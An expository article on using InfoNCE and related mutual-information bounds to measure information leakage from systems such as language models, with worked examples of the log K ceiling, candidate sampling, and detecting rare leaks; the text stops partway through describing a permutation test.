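# InfoNCE and other mutual-information lower bounds as measures of information leakage

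## What it means to measure a leak in bits

A system leaks information when an outsider can learn about a hidden value from something they can observe. A web server leaks if the time it takes to reply depends on a cryptographic key. A language model that holds one customer's records leaks if its replies to someone else depend on those records. Security researchers often express the size of a leak as mutual information, the average number of bits an observer gains about the secret. When the outputs are long or complicated, auditors can rarely calculate that number exactly, so they train neural networks to put a lower bound on it. InfoNCE is the best known of these bounds.

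### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Write S for the secret and Y for the output, meaning everything that the observer sees of the system. Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about S before any output arrives. If the secret takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has one bit. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is 3.32 bits per digit. No other distribution over 10,000 values has a higher entropy. The PINs that people choose for themselves have less: if half of all customers picked evenly among 20 favourites and the other half picked evenly among the remaining 9,980, the entropy would be 9.8 bits.

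Now suppose that the output shows the first two digits. A hundred PINs remain possible, so log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of uncertainty remain. The average of this remainder over all outputs is the conditional entropy, H(S|Y), and mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y).

For the PIN, the output leaks 13.29 − 6.64 = 6.64 bits (the last digit is off because the entropies are rounded). Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, use the same definitions for leaks in computer systems. They note that mutual information ranges from zero, when the secret and output are independent, to the smaller of the two entropies. An output therefore can't leak more information than the secret contains.

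A second way of writing the same number is the one that estimators use. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the divergence of the real joint distribution of secrets and outputs from the one that would hold if they had nothing to do with each other:

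I(S;Y) = Σ p(s,y) log₂ [p(s,y) / (p(s) p(y))].

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a secret and an output are to occur together than if they were independent. The PIN 4071 and the output "40" occur together with probability 1/10,000, because the PIN fixes the output. If they were independent, that probability would be 1/10,000 × 1/100. The density ratio is therefore 100, and its base-2 logarithm is 6.64. Every pair that can occur has the same ratio, so the average is also 6.64 bits.

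Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms instead, which gives the answer in nats. One nat is 1.443 bits, so the same leak is 4.61 nats.

Because mutual information is an average, very different leaks can have the same value. A second system that prints the whole PIN half the time and a fixed refusal otherwise also leaks 6.64 bits. But a thief with one guess succeeds against this system slightly more than half the time, compared with once in a hundred tries against the first. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) cites a starker example from the computer-security literature, which compares two systems that each hold a 128-bit secret. One outputs the entire secret whenever its value is a multiple of eight, and the other always outputs the first 17 bits. They leak about 16.2 and 17 bits respectively, yet an observer guesses the secret with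 a probability of at least 1/8 in the first case and 2⁻¹¹¹ in the second.

Issa and colleagues conclude that mutual information is a poor description of what an attacker gains. They propose maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the attacker's chance of correctly guessing any feature of the secret. By this measure the system that sometimes prints the PIN leaks 12.3 bits and the two-digit system still leaks 6.64. They also prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. Their objection is a good one, and it applies to every reading in bits of the kind discussed here. But maximal leakage is hard to estimate. The auditor has to know a lower limit on the probability of the rarest secret value, and the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for text.

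### From the formula to a matching task

An auditor could measure the leak from the two-digit system by counting. There are only 10,000 PINs and 100 outputs, so a large enough table of observations would give every probability in the formula. Counting does not work for language-model output because there are too many possible replies. A reply of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, so the auditor will almost never see the same long reply twice. Each reply in the table would then appear with only one secret, and the auditor would calculate a complete leak even if the system leaked nothing.

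Gupta and colleagues list this "curse of dimensionality" among the reasons classical estimators fail on leakage problems. The underlying difficulty is that investigators usually have samples but not the distributions they came from, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

A leak can sometimes be estimated directly. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, built a text generator whose seven-bit secret is which of 128 overlapping portions of a private corpus is the real one. After each token, the system updates the probability of all 128 possibilities, and the fall in entropy gives an estimate of the leak. This works because the designers can list every possible secret and calculate how probable each one makes the output. An outsider who sees only the text can't calculate those probabilities, and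 nobody can list every possible 128-bit key.

Searching the output for the secret can't replace measuring the leak, because a reply's length, formatting and style can all vary with a secret that the text never mentions (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*). An auditor doesn't know beforehand which features to look at, so a network is trained to find them.

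The network, called a critic, takes one secret and one output and returns a score for how well they match. To train it, the auditor collects pairs, picks an output, and mixes its true secret with K − 1 false ones taken from other pairs. The critic scores all K candidates, and training adjusts it to raise the true secret's score relative to the others. If the output has nothing to do with the secret, no critic can pick the true secret more often than once in K tries. If the output shows two digits of a PIN, a critic that has learned to compare those digits will rule out about 99 of every 100 false candidates.

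*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which introduced InfoNCE, showed that the best possible scores in this game are proportional to the density ratio. Training a network only on matching therefore moves it towards the quantity inside the formula for mutual information. The auditor does not need to know any of the probabilities or supply them to the network. InfoNCE then converts success at matching into bits, up to a limit of log K.

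Van den Oord and colleagues developed InfoNCE for representation learning, in which a network learns useful summaries of raw data without human labels, rather than for measuring leaks. Their network learned by picking the true continuation of a speech recording, image or text from among false ones, and they judged the summaries by how well a simple classifier could use them, for instance to recognise the speaker. They mentioned that the training loss also gives a lower bound on mutual information, but evaluating it was "not required for training". A year later Poole and colleagues gave what they describe as the first proof of the bound, without the approximation in the original derivation, and tested it against other estimators on problems with known answers. By then InfoNCE was used to estimate mutual information as well as to train networks, and an estimate that is far too low matters much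 more for measurement than for training.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and readings that are neither

A lower bound never exceeds the true mutual information. If a valid lower bound is 5 bits, the system leaks at least 5 bits, and a badly trained critic can only make the bound lower. This guarantee applies to the average over many samples, however, so a single estimate can exceed the true value by chance. The auditor must also compute the estimate on pairs not used to train the critic, because a large network can memorise which secret went with which output.

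An upper bound is a quantity that the true leak never exceeds. The entropy of the secret is always an upper bound, though seldom a useful one. A tighter bound requires knowledge of the system. Poole and colleagues explain the standard construction, which uses p(y|s), the probability of each output given each secret. The analyst chooses any convenient distribution q(y) as a stand-in for the overall distribution of outputs and averages log₂ [p(y|s) / q(y)] over real pairs of secrets and outputs. The result is too high by exactly the divergence D(p(y)‖q(y)), which is never negative, so the result never understates the leak. For the two-digit PIN system, a stand-in that spreads its probability evenly over 200 outputs, of which only 100 ever occur, gives 7.64 bits, which is one bit too high.

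A system can also be designed to guarantee an upper bound on the leak. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani add noise in proportion to the disagreement among the 128 candidate models, and prove that the leak per token stays within a chosen budget. At their strictest setting, a million tokens leak at most 0.00034 bits. The bound was about six times their direct estimate of the leak, which is close by the standards of the subject. Any figure in bits depends on what the auditor chooses as the secret S. Here S is only which portion of the corpus is the real one, so the bound does not stop the generator from producing a string it has memorised, which it still did at the same rate whether or not the real portion contained that string.

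Some estimators give neither an upper nor a lower bound. A prominent example is Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its formula is a lower bound in theory, but it subtracts the logarithm of an average over unrelated pairs, and a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate that average. A finite sample tends to miss those pairs, so the estimator subtracts too little and the estimate can exceed the true mutual information. Poole and colleagues therefore classify MINE's output as an estimate that isn't guaranteed to be either kind of bound. Gupta and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which one of their methods uses a classifier's error rate to calculate a lower and an upper limit on the mutual information and reports the midpoint. On a system with no leak, whose secret took one of its two values in only 30% of cases, the midpoint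 was above zero, falsely indicating a leak.

### Three questions for an auditor

If an auditor only needs to know whether a system leaks at all, it is enough for the lower bound to exceed zero by more than chance would explain, and its exact value hardly matters. To detect leaks this way, Gupta and colleagues apply a statistical test to repeated estimates, and they have used it to find timing leaks in servers running OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

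A lower bound shows only that the leak is at least a certain number of bits. We can tell how large the leak is only when an upper bound is close to the lower bound.

A customer or a regulator is more likely to ask whether the leak stays below some limit. Only an upper bound can answer that. In an example from *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a critic that gives every pair the same score gives a lower bound of zero even though the output is a full copy of an 8-bit secret. The title of *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) makes the same distinction between proving a leak and bounding its size. A witness is an output that contains the secret, and one witness proves a leak. The paper's test looks for a complete 16-character secret, in plain form or encoded in base64, so a reply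 with 15 of the 16 characters would not count.

### Planted secrets and secrets found in the wild

The 16-character secrets in that test were fictitious, and the auditors had trained the model on them. For measurement, a planted secret is one that the auditor drew at random, so its distribution is known exactly. Researchers who plant secrets in training data call them canaries. Fairoze and colleagues instead planted random numbers in a model's input, with each digit carrying 3.32 bits.

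An auditor who knows H(S), the entropy of the secret, can check every reading against it. As *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) notes, mutual information cannot exceed H(S), so a reading of 15 bits for a random four-digit PIN is an error. Knowing H(S) also allows a second kind of lower bound. If a network can guess the secret from the output, its average uncertainty about the right answer is at least H(S|Y), so subtracting this uncertainty from H(S) gives a lower bound on the leak in bits.

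An auditor can also score a single planted secret, using a measure that *The Secret Sharer* (2018) calls exposure. The auditor ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it, then subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the planted secret's rank from the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. A planted four-digit PIN ranked first has an exposure of 13.3 bits, and one ranked hundredth has 6.64. Half of all unplanted PINs would score 1 bit or more, so a single low score is not evidence of a leak. Exposure can rise before the model ever writes out the secret, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it alongside tests of generated text.

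The distribution of real secrets, such as passwords or diagnoses, is usually unknown. InfoNCE can still handle them because its false candidates are the secrets from other pairs, but the auditor cannot check the estimate against H(S). Real secrets are also correlated with other facts. If a diagnosis and the reply both depend on the patient's age, the estimate includes information that an observer who knows the age already had.

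An auditor who plants secrets, or canaries, must also decide what they should look like. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes this choice for models trained on private text. Canaries unlike anything else in the data tend to leave the strongest trace, so they indicate the worst-case risk. Canaries that resemble real records may do more to reassure the people those records belong to.

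## A password copied into the output: how InfoNCE works and why it stops at log K

The simplest planted secret to audit is a password that the system prints in full. The leak then equals the entropy of the secret, which for m equally likely passwords is log₂ m bits: 2 bits for four passwords, 8 for 256, and 128 for a random 128-bit key. Finding this leak doesn't require a neural network, but the example lets us calculate exactly what InfoNCE reports with a perfect critic. Any shortfall must then come from the method and not from poor training.

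### One batch, step by step

The auditor draws K pairs of secrets and outputs, each independently of the others. For every output yᵢ, the critic f gives a score f(sⱼ, yᵢ) to each of the K secrets in the batch. In the form that Poole and colleagues use, with base-2 logarithms and with secrets as the candidates, the reading is the average over all K outputs of

log₂ [ exp f(sᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(sⱼ, yᵢ) ) ].

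The numerator is for the true secret, and the denominator is the average over all K candidates, including the true one. Each such term is a score for one output, and the long-run average of these scores over many batches is the InfoNCE bound.

Suppose there are four equally likely passwords, A, B, C and D, and the batch size is also four. The auditor draws B, D, B and A. The draws are independent, so repeats are normal. Suppose the critic is only half trained, and scores a password 2 if it matches the output and 0 if it does not.

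For the output "D", the exponentials are 7.39 for the candidate D and 1 for each of the other three. Dividing each by their total, 10.39, turns the scores into probabilities, an operation called a softmax. The true candidate gets 0.71. A blind guess would give it 0.25, so the per-output score is log₂(0.71/0.25) = 1.51 bits.

Two candidates match the output "B", the true one and a false one that happens to be the same password. Each gets a probability of 0.44, so the per-output score is 0.82 bits. Two outputs in the batch score 1.51 bits and two score 0.82, so the average is 1.16 bits.

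More training would widen the difference between the scores of matching and non-matching passwords. The probability of D would approach 1, and its per-output score would approach 2 bits. The probability of each B would approach only 1/2, for a score of 1 bit, because the two candidates are identical. Even with a perfect critic, the estimate for this batch is therefore 1.5 bits, although the system leaks 2. A batch with four different passwords, which happens 9% of the time, would give 2 bits, and one with the same password four times would give zero. The perfect critic's average estimate over all possible batches is 1.32 bits.

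InfoNCE depends only on the differences between the scores for the same output. If the critic added 5 to every score for the output "D", each exponential would grow by the same factor and the softmax would cancel it. Training on InfoNCE therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Poole and colleagues note that adding any function of the output to the best critic leaves it optimal. Here the density ratio is 4 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, but a critic that learned 400 and 0 would give the same InfoNCE estimate.

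### Why no critic can read more than log K

The exponential of the true candidate appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The sum over all candidates is at least as large as that one exponential, so the fraction can't exceed K and a per-output score can't exceed log₂ K. This limit, called the batch ceiling, holds for every critic and every system.

Poole and colleagues also describe a variant of the formula for cases where the analyst knows the output probabilities p(y|s). It uses those probabilities in place of the critic's exponentials and averages the denominator over only the K − 1 false candidates. Leaving out the true candidate removes the ceiling and turns the lower bound into an upper bound. This upper bound is useless for a copied password, because the denominator is zero and the result is infinite whenever no false candidate matches.

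The algebra proves the ceiling, but the matching game better explains why it exists. A dealer rolls a K-sided die to choose the true secret's position in the line-up of candidates, and the player assigns each position a probability of holding the secret.

Before looking, the player considers all K positions equally likely, which is log₂ K bits of uncertainty. Looking at the output and the candidates reduces this uncertainty by at most log₂ K bits. The critic's softmax is one way to assign probabilities to the positions, and the InfoNCE bound is log₂ K minus the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true position. The correct probabilities minimize this average, so no critic can beat a player who uses them. Van den Oord and colleagues used Bayes' rule to show that the correct probability for each candidate is its density ratio divided by the sum of all K density ratios.

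So InfoNCE measures how much the player learns about a position. With 64 candidates, that is at most 6 bits, whether the output reveals 6 bits of the secret or 128.

### Why even the best reading is below the true leak

The same game shows that InfoNCE is a lower bound, and how far below the truth it falls. Fix one output and consider three ways of producing a line-up of K candidates:

- P₁ puts the true secret in position 1 and random secrets everywhere else. The choice of position makes no difference, because all positions are alike.
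- M is the mixture that the player actually faces, with the true secret in a position chosen at random.
- Q is pure noise, with random secrets in all K positions and no true one among them.

P₁ and Q differ only in position 1, where P₁ follows the distribution of secrets given the output and Q follows the overall distribution of secrets. Averaged over outputs, the divergence of P₁ from Q is therefore exactly the mutual information, I(S;Y). Now split the logarithm:

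log₂(P₁/Q) = log₂(P₁/M) + log₂(M/Q).

Averaging the left side over real line-ups gives I(S;Y). The average of log₂(P₁/M) is the amount that the player can learn about the position, which is the best reading any critic can reach. The average of log₂(M/Q) is the divergence of the mixture from pure noise. Rearranged, this gives

best reading = I(S;Y) − D(M‖Q).

A divergence is never negative, so the best reading can't exceed the mutual information, and a worse critic gives a lower reading. The divergence is zero only if M and Q are the same, which requires the output to be independent of the secret. InfoNCE therefore understates every real leak at every finite batch size, even when log₂ K is far larger than the leak.

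The missing term, D(M‖Q), measures how easily someone who sees the output could tell a line-up containing a true secret from one made up at random. With four passwords and four candidates, this is fairly easy, because a random line-up contains no match for the output 32% of the time, whereas a real one always contains at least one. The missing term is then 0.68 bits. With 64 candidates, a random line-up contains about 16 copies of the right password, so one more is hard to detect and the term shrinks to 0.03 bits. This is why the bound tightens as the batch grows, as van den Oord and colleagues observed.

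### The copied secret in numbers

For a copied secret, we can calculate the best reading directly. Let C be the number of false candidates that happen to equal the true secret. Each of the K − 1 false candidates does so with probability 1/m, independently of the others, so C follows a binomial distribution with K − 1 trials. A perfect critic divides its probability equally among the 1 + C identical candidates and gives the true one 1/(1 + C). Hence

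best reading = log₂ K − E[log₂(1 + C)],

where E stands for the average.

With four passwords and four candidates, the three false candidates can take 4³ = 64 combinations of values. The true secret matches none of the false candidates in 27 combinations, one in another 27, two in 9, and all three in 1. The average of log₂(1 + C) is then (27 × 1 + 9 × 1.585 + 1 × 2)/64 = 0.68, so the best reading is 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

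| Equally likely secrets (m) | True leak (bits) | Batch size (K) | Batch ceiling (bits) | Best possible reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 64 | 6.00 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 32 | 5.00 | 4.71 |
| 256 | 8.00 | 64 | 6.00 | 5.77 |
| 2²⁰ | 20.00 | 64 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2¹²⁸ | 128.00 | 64 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2²⁰ | 20.00 | 2²⁰ | 20.00 | 19.17 |

The row for 100 secrets also describes the system that shows the first two digits of a PIN, because one false PIN in a hundred ties with the true one. InfoNCE measures at most 4.71 of the 6.64 bits that this system leaks.

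At a batch size of 64, the best readings for the 20-bit and 128-bit secrets differ by 0.00006 bits, far less than the random variation in any real measurement. A developer who cut the leak from 128 bits to 20 would see no improvement, and training a defence to lower this reading would not reward that reduction.

For the 8-bit password, the estimate is 5.77 bits rather than the ceiling of 6.00, because about one line-up in five contains a second copy of the right password. An auditor who saw 5.77 might reasonably think that the ceiling had not limited the estimate and that the system leaked a little under 6 bits, when it leaked all 8.

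Repeating the measurement with larger batches is a better test. For the 8-bit password, batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256 give best readings of 5.77, 6.55 and 7.17 bits, so each doubling adds less than the one before. For the 128-bit key, the same batch sizes give 6, 7 and 8 bits. A reading that rises by a full bit with every doubling is still at the log K ceiling.

### What a larger batch costs

Researchers commonly use batches of a few hundred or fewer. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, used 128 candidates and noted that this caps the estimate at about 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. They also tried batches of up to 512, which raise the cap to 9 bits. Both caps are too low to measure the full leak of a random four-digit PIN, which contains 13.3 bits.

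Each further bit requires twice as many candidates. A reading of 20 bits takes 2²⁰, or about a million, and a reading of 128 bits would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million candidates are enough to reach 20 bits only if the secret has many more than 20 bits. If it has exactly 20, on average one wrong candidate will match it by chance, and the best reading is 19.17 bits. Reaching 19.9 bits for that secret takes about eight million candidates.

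The amount of computation depends on the critic. Tschannen and colleagues distinguish separable critics, which process the secret and the output separately and combine the results with a simple product, from joint critics, which feed both into one network. In a full batch of 2²⁰ pairs, the critic scores every secret against every output, which makes about 1.1 trillion combinations. A separable critic needs about two million network runs and 1.1 trillion simple products, while a joint critic needs 1.1 trillion network runs. Storing the scores alone at four bytes each would take 4.4 terabytes. The auditor can avoid most of this computation and storage by testing a few hundred outputs against a million candidates each, but the estimate is then an average over fewer outputs.

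In theory, the critic doesn't need large batches for training. The best scores are the same for every batch size, so Poole and colleagues point out that an analyst can train the critic on small batches and use a large one only for the final measurement. In practice, small batches provide little training signal for learning the details. Suppose a 128-bit password is printed in full and the critic has learned to compare only the first ten bits. With 64 candidates, the estimate is 5.94 bits, against 6.00 for a perfect critic, so further training on batches of that size can add only 0.06 bits to the estimate by teaching the critic to compare the other 118. With a million candidates, the same critic can't distinguish the true password from about 1,000 false ones, so the estimate is 10 bits, against 20 for a perfect critic.

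An auditor who planted the secrets can generate a million false candidates from the same known distribution without running the system again. If the secrets were already in the data, the auditor has to take the false candidates from the sample, so K can't be larger than the sample size N and the estimate can't exceed log N.

### Is InfoNCE an estimate of mutual information?

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the missing term. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, they argue that InfoNCE "should not be regarded as a valid MI estimator" because it approaches a different quantity, a K-way Jensen-Shannon divergence.

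The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average of their divergences from their even mixture. It can't exceed one bit, because it is the information that a single draw gives about which of the two distributions it came from. The K-way version does the same with K distributions and can't exceed log₂ K bits. In the matching game, the K distributions are the line-ups with the true secret in position 1, in position 2 and so on, and their mixture is M. The K-way divergence therefore equals the best reading in the formula above.

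The argument is correct for a fixed batch size. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow, and InfoNCE with fixed K is not. If an auditor of the four-password system keeps K at four, the reading will settle at 1.32 bits instead of 2, even with a billion outputs and an optimal critic. The reading is still a valid lower bound, so the auditor can report that the system leaks at least 1.32 bits, but not that it leaks about 1.32 bits. For any leak whose density ratios have a finite average over real pairs, the reading approaches the true value as K grows, though for large leaks it does so far too slowly to help in practice.

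Ryu and colleagues also propose a fix, InfoNCE-anchor, in which some line-ups contain no true secret and the critic has to detect which ones. This sets the overall level of the scores, so they estimate the density ratio itself.

Their first version, from October 2025, contains a further claim that an auditor should not use. It gives a closed formula as an upper limit on any InfoNCE reading. For a true divergence of D bits the formula is

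D − log₂[1 + (2ᴰ − 1)/K].

With D = 2 and K = 4, the formula gives 1.19 bits. The perfect critic for four copied passwords gives 1.32 bits, which can be checked by enumerating the 64 combinations of false candidates. At K = 64, the formula gives 1.93 bits and the perfect critic gives 1.97.

The error is in one step of the proof, which applies Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average) in the wrong direction. Applied correctly, the inequality makes the formula a lower bound, not an upper bound, on the best critic's reading for a copied secret with equally likely values. The result about the K-way divergence does not depend on this step.

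A Jensen-Shannon divergence can still give a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler Divergences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ordinary two-way Jensen-Shannon divergence, which an auditor can approach by training a classifier to tell true pairs from unrelated ones. This conversion removes the fixed ceiling in principle, but large leaks are hard to tell apart because their two-way divergences are nearly equal. A copied 20-bit secret gives 0.99999 bits, and a copied 128-bit secret gives 1 bit to more than thirty decimal places. To distinguish them, an auditor would need a classifier and a sample good enough to measure the divergence accurately to the fifth decimal place.

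All of these calculations assume the best possible critic. Tschannen and colleagues showed that the InfoNCE reading also depends on how easily the critic can use the information. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and passed each half through a network that was invertible by design. An invertible network can't lose information, so the mutual information between the two encoded halves stayed constant throughout training. The InfoNCE reading rose anyway, because the networks learned to present the same information in a form that suited the simple critic. For the same reason, a leakage audit can underestimate a leak. A system that encrypts its password with a fixed key and prints the result still leaks every bit of the password in the sense of mutual information, but the reading may be close to zero if the critic can't undo the encryption.

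### Why false candidates must be drawn independently

A reading above the true leak is a more serious error, because the reading is then no longer a lower bound. This can happen when the auditor's choice of false candidates depends on the true secret.

Suppose the auditor of the four-password system thinks duplicates are unfair to the critic and replaces every false candidate that matches the true password. With 64 candidates, a perfect critic now finds the true one every time, and the estimate is 6 bits, although the secret contains only 2. The extra 4 bits come from the auditor's procedure. The true password appears once among the candidates and each of the other three appears about 21 times, so a critic could pick it out without seeing the output.

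Listing every possible password exactly once does not cause this problem when all are equally likely, because the list then gives no hint about which one is correct. With A, B, C and D as the four candidates, a perfect critic gives an estimate of exactly 2 bits. This is the lower bound that an auditor can calculate when H(S) is known.

The proof by Poole and colleagues shows where independence matters. They add the K − 1 false candidates to the true secret and ask how much information the whole set carries about the output. If the false candidates are independent of both the secret and the output, the answer is still I(S;Y). They then use a critic that divides the true candidate's score by the average score of the batch. The bound they start from has a correction term that compares the candidates with an output unrelated to any of them. With such an output, no position in the batch is special,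 so the ratio averages exactly 1 and the correction becomes a constant. These steps no longer hold if the auditor selects the false candidates by looking at the true secret.

With real data, the selection of candidates is often less obvious than removing duplicates. A system whose replies reveal only which of two equally large hospitals treated a patient leaks 1 bit. With 64 independently drawn candidates, the best reading is 0.99 bits. If the auditor takes all the false candidates from the other hospital, a critic that checks only the hospital gives a reading of 6 bits. If the records are sorted by hospital and each batch contains consecutive records, most batches come from a single hospital and the reading drops to almost zero.

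Choosing the false candidates deliberately can be sensible when the aim is to train a network rather than to measure something. Van den Oord and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them when training a network to recognize speech sounds. Accuracy was 65.5% when the false candidates all came from the same speaker as the true one, 64.6% when they came from a mixture of speakers, and 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers but never from the current recording.

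The choice of false candidates changes what the estimate measures. If every false candidate shares the speaker of the true one, recognising the voice doesn't help the critic, and the estimate covers only what the recording reveals beyond the speaker's identity. If no false candidate shares the speaker, the critic can pick the true one every time by recognising the voice, and the estimate can reach log K even if the recording and the true candidate have little else in common. Shuffling the pairs before forming batches and drawing the false candidates independently of the true secret avoids both problems.

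## A secret that escapes in one output out of a hundred: what the ceiling does to an alarm

The copied password leaked in every output. Suppose instead that an assistant holds a random 128-bit key and prints it in full in 1% of its outputs, while the other 99% are unrelated to the key. An output that contains the key removes all 128 bits of the observer's uncertainty and any other output removes none, so the mutual information is 0.01 × 128 = 1.28 bits.

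With a batch size of 64, a perfect critic identifies the right key whenever the output contains it, and that output scores log₂ 64 = 6 bits. For every other output, all 64 candidates look equally likely, so the score is zero. The average estimate is therefore at most 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 bits, about 1/21 of the true value.

The batch ceiling can reduce an average reading even when that reading is far below it. Here the average is 0.06 bits and the ceiling is 6, but the cap applies to each output's score before averaging, and it removes 122 of the 128 bits from every leaking output. Because 99 outputs in 100 add nothing to the average, it ends up far below the ceiling.

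Doubling the batch size gives a weaker warning here than it did for the copied key. The reading rises from 0.06 to 0.07 and then to 0.08 bits, because only the leaking outputs gain one bit with each doubling. Sampling noise would hide such a small rise if the auditor collected new outputs each time. Scoring the same outputs at both batch sizes avoids this, because the leaking ones then rise by exactly one bit and the others don't change. Larger batches alone help little, since even a million candidates raise the reading only to 0.20 bits.

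### Sampling noise, and leaks that the sample misses

The number of outputs that contain the key varies around ten in a sample of 1,000. Each output scores either 6 or 0 bits, so the scores have a standard deviation of 6 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.60 bits, and their average has a standard error of 0.60/√1,000, or 0.019 bits. About 95% of such samples contain between 5 and 16 leaking outputs and give readings between 0.030 and 0.096 bits.

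If only 0.1% of outputs leak, the true mutual information is 0.128 bits and the best reading is 0.006. The bigger problem is that a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no leaking output. No estimator could then find the leak, with or without a ceiling. The auditor needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If none of 1,000 outputs leaks, the auditor still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a system that prints the key in 0.3% of its outputs and so leaks 0.38 bits per output.

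An attacker who sends a thousand requests to the system that leaks in 0.1% of outputs has a 63% chance of getting the key. For the system that leaks in 1%, a hundred requests give the same chance. If an attacker can repeat requests, the auditor can too, by planting a key, collecting 100 outputs and treating them as one long output. For the 1% system, this raises the true leak to 81 bits and the best reading to 3.8 bits. The reading is still about 21 times too low, but it is clearly distinguishable from noise.

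### Four ways to use the reading as a signal

An auditor can use a reading to test whether a system leaks at all, to set off an alarm above a threshold, to rank several systems, or to check a repair. Each system in this table holds a random 128-bit key, and the critic is perfect.

| What the output reveals | True leak (bits) | Best reading at K = 64 (bits) | Score of a leaking output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
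| The whole key, every time | 128 | 6.00 | 6 |
| The first 20 bits of the key, every time | 20 | 6.00 | 6 |
| The whole key, in 1% of outputs | 1.28 | 0.06 | 6 |
| One bit of the key, every time | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| The whole key, in 0.1% of outputs | 0.128 | 0.006 | 6 |
| A guess at one bit, right 64% of the time | 0.06 | 0.06 | +0.36 or −0.47 |

A saturated bound can still be used to test whether there is any leak. At any batch size of two or more, the best reading is zero if the output is independent of the secret and positive if it isn't, so the cap can't reduce a leak's best reading to zero. The cap also doesn't make this leak harder to distinguish from sampling noise, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. When the key escapes in 1% of outputs, the expected reading is 3.2 standard errors above zero. Without a cap, each leaking output would score 128 bits,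 so the average would be 1.28 bits and the standard error 0.40, which is also a ratio of 3.2.

With 64 candidates, no reading can exceed 6 bits, so an alarm set at 10 bits never fires, however much the system leaks. A lower threshold can still miss rare leaks. A system that prints the key in 16% of its outputs leaks 20 bits per output on average, but the best reading is 0.96 bits, too low to trigger an alarm set at 1 bit. If an alarm does fire, the leak is above the threshold, sampling error aside.

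The error bars don't reflect this underestimate. Poole and colleagues found that InfoNCE has high bias and low variance when the batch is small and the mutual information is large. In the extreme case, where a key is copied into every output, every score is 6 bits, so the standard error is practically zero even though the estimate is 122 bits too low.

InfoNCE can fail to separate systems or, worse, rank them in the wrong order. Systems that leak 20 and 128 bits in every output both score 6 bits. A system that always shows one bit of the key scores 0.99 bits, sixteen times the score of a system that prints the whole key in 1% of its outputs, although the first system leaks less. InfoNCE mostly ranks systems by how often they leak, with each leaking output counting for at most log K.

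The best reading can miss a successful repair because it is the same whether the rare outputs leak 128 bits or 20. It does fall when a repair makes the leak rarer. Going from 1% of outputs to 0.1% lowers it from 0.06 to 0.006. But the reading can also rise when a patch reduces the leak. If the assistant used to print the whole key in 1% of outputs and now prints its first eight bits in 5%, the true leak falls from 1.28 bits to 0.40, while the best reading rises from 0.06 to 0.29.

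Statistical tests for a change don't help with a saturated reading. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) proposes one based on symmetry. If two values of mutual information are equal, reversing the sign of their difference should not affect the result. Applied to the cut from 128 bits to 20, such a test would correctly find no change in the readings, but this would be useless to the developer, who wants to know about the leak itself. A saturated estimator can only check whether a repair is complete, because that requires only a test for any leak.

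### A permutation test on held-out pairs

The expected reading for a system without a leak is not exactly zero if the critic is imperfect, and it depends on the critic and the data. A permutation test finds out what readings to expect by breaking the link between secrets and outputs on purpose. For InfoNCE it goes like this:

1. Split the pairs into two parts, train the critic on one part, and then leave it unchanged.
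2. Calculate the reading on the held-out pairs.
3. Shuffle the held-out secrets, so that each output gets a secret from a randomly chosen pair, and calculate the reading again with the same critic and batch size.
4. Repeat the shuffle m times and count how many of the shuffled readings are at least as high as the real one. Call this number b.
5. Report the p-value, (b + 1)/(m + 1), and declare a leak if it is below a level chosen in advance.

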